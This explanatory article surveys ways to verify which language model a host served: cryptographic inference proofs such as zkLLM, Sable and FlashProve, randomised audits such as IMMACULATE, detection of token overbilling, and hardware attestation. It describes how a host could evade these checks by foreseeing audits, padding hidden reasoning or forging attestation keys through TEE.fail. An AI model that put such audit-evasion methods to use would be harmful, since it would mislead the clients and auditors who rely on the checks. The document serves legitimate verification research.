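The arithmetic takes place in a finite field based on a prime $p$, so adding up $p$ copies of any number gives 0. A host that used the same false pair exactly $p$ times would therefore pass the check. In Sable, the system that Solberg built for open models, $p$ is about 2.1 billion. A sequence of 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups, so Sable splits them into batches smaller than $p$ and checks each batch separately.

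### How long a proof takes

Proofs for language models still looked impractically slow in 2025, when Karvonen and colleagues repeated an estimate that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, but one proof can cover all the tokens of a completed answer, just as one pass through the model can check them all.

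The best measured results now come from FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented on 2 November. Anthropic's red team built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick. This open model has 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. The figures for FlashProve below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and those for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

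| System | Model | Proving speed on one graphics processor | Size of a proof | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 134.8 MiB | 19 seconds on one processor core | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 110 tokens per second | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 seconds on 24 threads | Yes |

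The tests used different hardware and different models, so the table is only a rough comparison. Solberg estimates that Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM after adjusting for the number of weights and tokens.

In August, a start-up called Attestable also announced proofs for language models. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that the company calls its measurements alpha results and limits requests to 16,000 tokens. The measurements show 53 to 77 tokens per second, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), but Attestable hasn't published its code.

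FlashProve's proofs take 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with vLLM. The vLLM figure covers only reading the text, which is faster than writing it, so the ratio to an ordinary service would be somewhat lower. The host also spends about 39 minutes preparing a commitment that covers about 16 million requests. One processor proving 110 tokens per second would need nearly five years to prove that many requests of 1,024 tokens each.

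FlashProve can't yet prove the answers of an ordinary commercial service. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many conversations contain, and proves an integer version of the model that always picks the most probable token. According to Solberg, that token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences were independent, an ordinary 100-token answer would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching throughout, even at the lower rate. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of the 192 ordinary replies in Anthropic's own test matched throughout. A host that wants to offer these proofs therefore has to serve the integer model.

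By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the token that follows the given text. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but accepts some that are not the most probable. Solberg also notes that a reply the host has cut short passes as a complete, shorter one. Sable's proofs cover every token, the random draws and the point where the answer stops. But each proof leaks a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the whole model, so a company with a closed model couldn't use Sable as it stands.

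Anthropic used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound. The Lean result doesn't cover the fast program that clients would use to check proofs, which is separate code. FlashProve is an unmaintained research artifact, according to its project page, and Ticong found no announcement that Anthropic will add it to its commercial Claude services.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that gives up some certainty for speed. The host commits to every internal value of a computation, then opens, or reveals, the values and weights along one path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and each opening took 0.007 milliseconds. The method relies on the assumption that a substitute neural network's internal values would differ recognisably from the promised model's, which could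 be false for a cleverly built substitute. The method also reveals some of the weights to the verifier.

### Checking a random few

A host can prove only a sample of its answers. If proving an answer takes 94 times as much computing as producing it, proving one answer in 10,000 adds less than 1% to the total computing.

Suppose 1% of a host's answers are false and a check always recognises a false one. Then 300 random checks find at least one false answer with probability $1 - 0.99^{300} = 0.95$, whether the host serves a million requests or a billion.

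This works only if the host can't foresee which answers the client will check. Otherwise it can answer those requests properly and falsify the rest, and no number of checks will help. If the host recognises half of the checks, only 150 count, and the chance of detection falls to 78%. The client should therefore ask for the proof only after it has the answer, and its test requests should look like its ordinary ones. Before the host learns of the check, it must also have committed itself to what it did, as in VeriML's checks of a training run.

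Random checks deter a host that cheats often, but they do little for a client who fears one altered answer at a critical moment. If an intruder falsifies one answer in a million, it takes about 3 million checks to have the same 95% chance of catching at least one.

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, designed a full auditing system on this principle. It also avoids the need to serve an integer model:

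1. The host publishes a commitment to a high-precision version of its model.
2. With every answer, the host sends a commitment to the raw scores from which it chose each token. It keeps the scores for a while.
3. An auditor, posing as an ordinary customer, gets an answer, then identifies itself and demands a proof.
4. The host reruns the request on the high-precision model, forcing it to follow the same tokens. It proves how far the original probabilities were from the high-precision ones at each step.
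5. The auditor flags the answer if too many steps show a large distance.

Guo and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of probabilities by adding up the differences and halving the total. If the host's model gives "Canberra" 0.78 and "Sydney" 0.22, and the high-precision model gives them 0.80 and 0.20, the distance is 0.02. On Llama-3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps with ordinary 16-bit weights, 1.7% with 8-bit weights, and 11% when the 8-billion-parameter model was used instead.

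Guo and colleagues set the thresholds strictly enough that fewer than 1 in 100,000 honest answers should be flagged. At those thresholds, a single answer from 8-bit weights was flagged only 1.3% to 10.3% of the time, and one from a smaller model 42% to 99% of the time. Even low rates can be enough to catch a cheating host if the auditor checks many answers. By the same arithmetic as for IRIS, if a host cheats on one request in ten and each false answer has a 1% chance of being flagged, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of at least one flag.

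To protect honest hosts, Guo and colleagues would tolerate up to three flags in 3,000 daily checks. A host that cheats on one request in ten would then fail on at least 30% of days and have less than a 1 in 40,000 chance of passing every day for a month.

Keeping the records slowed an honest host by 0.3% to 1%. A proof took 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request. The false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 was extrapolated from a few thousand requests, too few to measure such a low rate directly.

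The prototype reruns the model in a protected area of an Intel processor and relies on the chip's signature rather than a cryptographic proof. A zero-knowledge proof could be used instead, but Guo and colleagues didn't measure how long one would take for this computation.

### Hidden tokens on the bill

Clients can't detect overbilling for hidden reasoning by testing the answers, because an answer looks the same whether the host billed for 2,000 tokens or 20,000. In IMMACULATE, the proof that checks the model can also check the token count, because the host has to derive both the answer and the count from the steps it committed to.

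If the host made 2,000 steps and reports 20,000, the proof fails. The host could add 18,000 meaningless steps to its record, but the high-precision model would give their tokens very low probabilities, and the padding would show up in the distances. Guo and colleagues prove that inflating the count amounts to running a different model, so they didn't test overbilling separately. The audit's reliability at catching small amounts of padding therefore remains unmeasured.

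*CoIn* proposed a check that takes less computation and verifies the number of hidden tokens and their relevance to the answer. Guo and colleagues object that a host could produce relevant padding with a cheap model. They also discuss a proposal by Velasco and colleagues to charge by the character, so that a host gains nothing by splitting the same text into more tokens. But clients still can't count the characters in reasoning they can't see.

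No such audit can show that long reasoning was necessary. If the promised model produces far more reasoning than a task needs, the proof is still valid and the bill is still accurate, but the client pays for the excess.

### Attested hardware

Attestation replaces the mathematical proof with a signature from the chip. Slalom used it in 2018 for the small part of a network that ran inside a protected area. For a hosted language model, the client must follow a chain of four links.

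The manufacturer puts a secret key into each processor and signs a certificate for the matching public key, so the client can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

**The software.** As the protected machine starts, it hashes each program before running it and folds the result into a running total called the measurement:

$$M_i = H(M_{i-1},\, H(\text{program}_i)).$$

A program that starts later can add to the measurement but can't remove what earlier programs added. The client compares the final measurement with the one it expects. This comparison is informative only if somebody the client trusts has read the source code and confirmed that it produces the expected measurement.

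The measured software must hash the model's weights as it loads them and include that hash in what the chip signs. Otherwise the signature covers only the program that runs the model, and the host can load any model into that program.

The client sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the measurement and a public key that the protected software has just created. Because the number is new, the host can't replay an old signature. The client then encrypts its request with the signed key, which stops the host from showing the client one machine's signature and answering from another. This second protection fails if an intermediary decrypts the traffic on the way.

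Language models run mostly on graphics processors, so these processors need their own keys and signatures. The protected software checks the graphics processor's signature before sending it any weights.

Attestation has far less overhead than a proof. Guo and colleagues cite a measured overhead of about 20% on Nvidia's H100. However, the protection is available only on certain Nvidia GPUs. Guo and colleagues point out that large services on other chips, such as Google's TPUs, would need costly redesigns. Anthropic runs part of its Claude service on TPUs.

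Some companies already use attestation, mainly to keep data secret. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. The phone sends data only to servers that can show they run software Apple has listed publicly. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces joint research on protecting its weights and its users' data in a similar way. Clients could also use attestation to learn which model answered them, but only if the host includes the weights in the signed record and lets clients see it.

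The client also has to trust the chip, and researchers have repeatedly broken protected areas of this kind. Some attacks run from other software on the same machine, and manufacturers can often fix those with updates. Others need physical access. In October 2025 researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to recover attestation keys from recent Intel processors by recording the traffic between a processor and its memory. Someone with such a key can sign a false statement about which software is running. Chip makers generally exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, but the host that the client wants to check has physical access to the servers.

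### From a hash to a tested model

If every link holds, a client learns the hash of the file that answered its request. For an open model, it can compare this hash with that of the published weights. For a closed model, the hash, like the commitments in Slalom, can confirm that the file hasn't changed, but not that it is the model whose test results persuaded the client to buy.

A commitment in a zero-knowledge proof has the same limitation. Test scores are normally published under a model's name, and the developer chooses which file to serve under that name. To connect the scores to a particular file, the evaluator has to get attested or proved answers during the test and publish the hash with the scores. Peng and colleagues describe an alternative, verifiable testing, in which the developer proves that a committed model achieved a given score on a given set of questions.

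An evaluator needs the signed record to cover the system prompt, the sampling settings and any classifiers, as well as the weights. Claude Code's answers got worse in 2026 because its settings and instructions changed, although the model's name stayed the same, and the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 could work by rewriting the prompt. Services that let a model search the web or run programs need further checks. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proofs cover only the model's own computation, so a host could run the right model and feed it invented search results.
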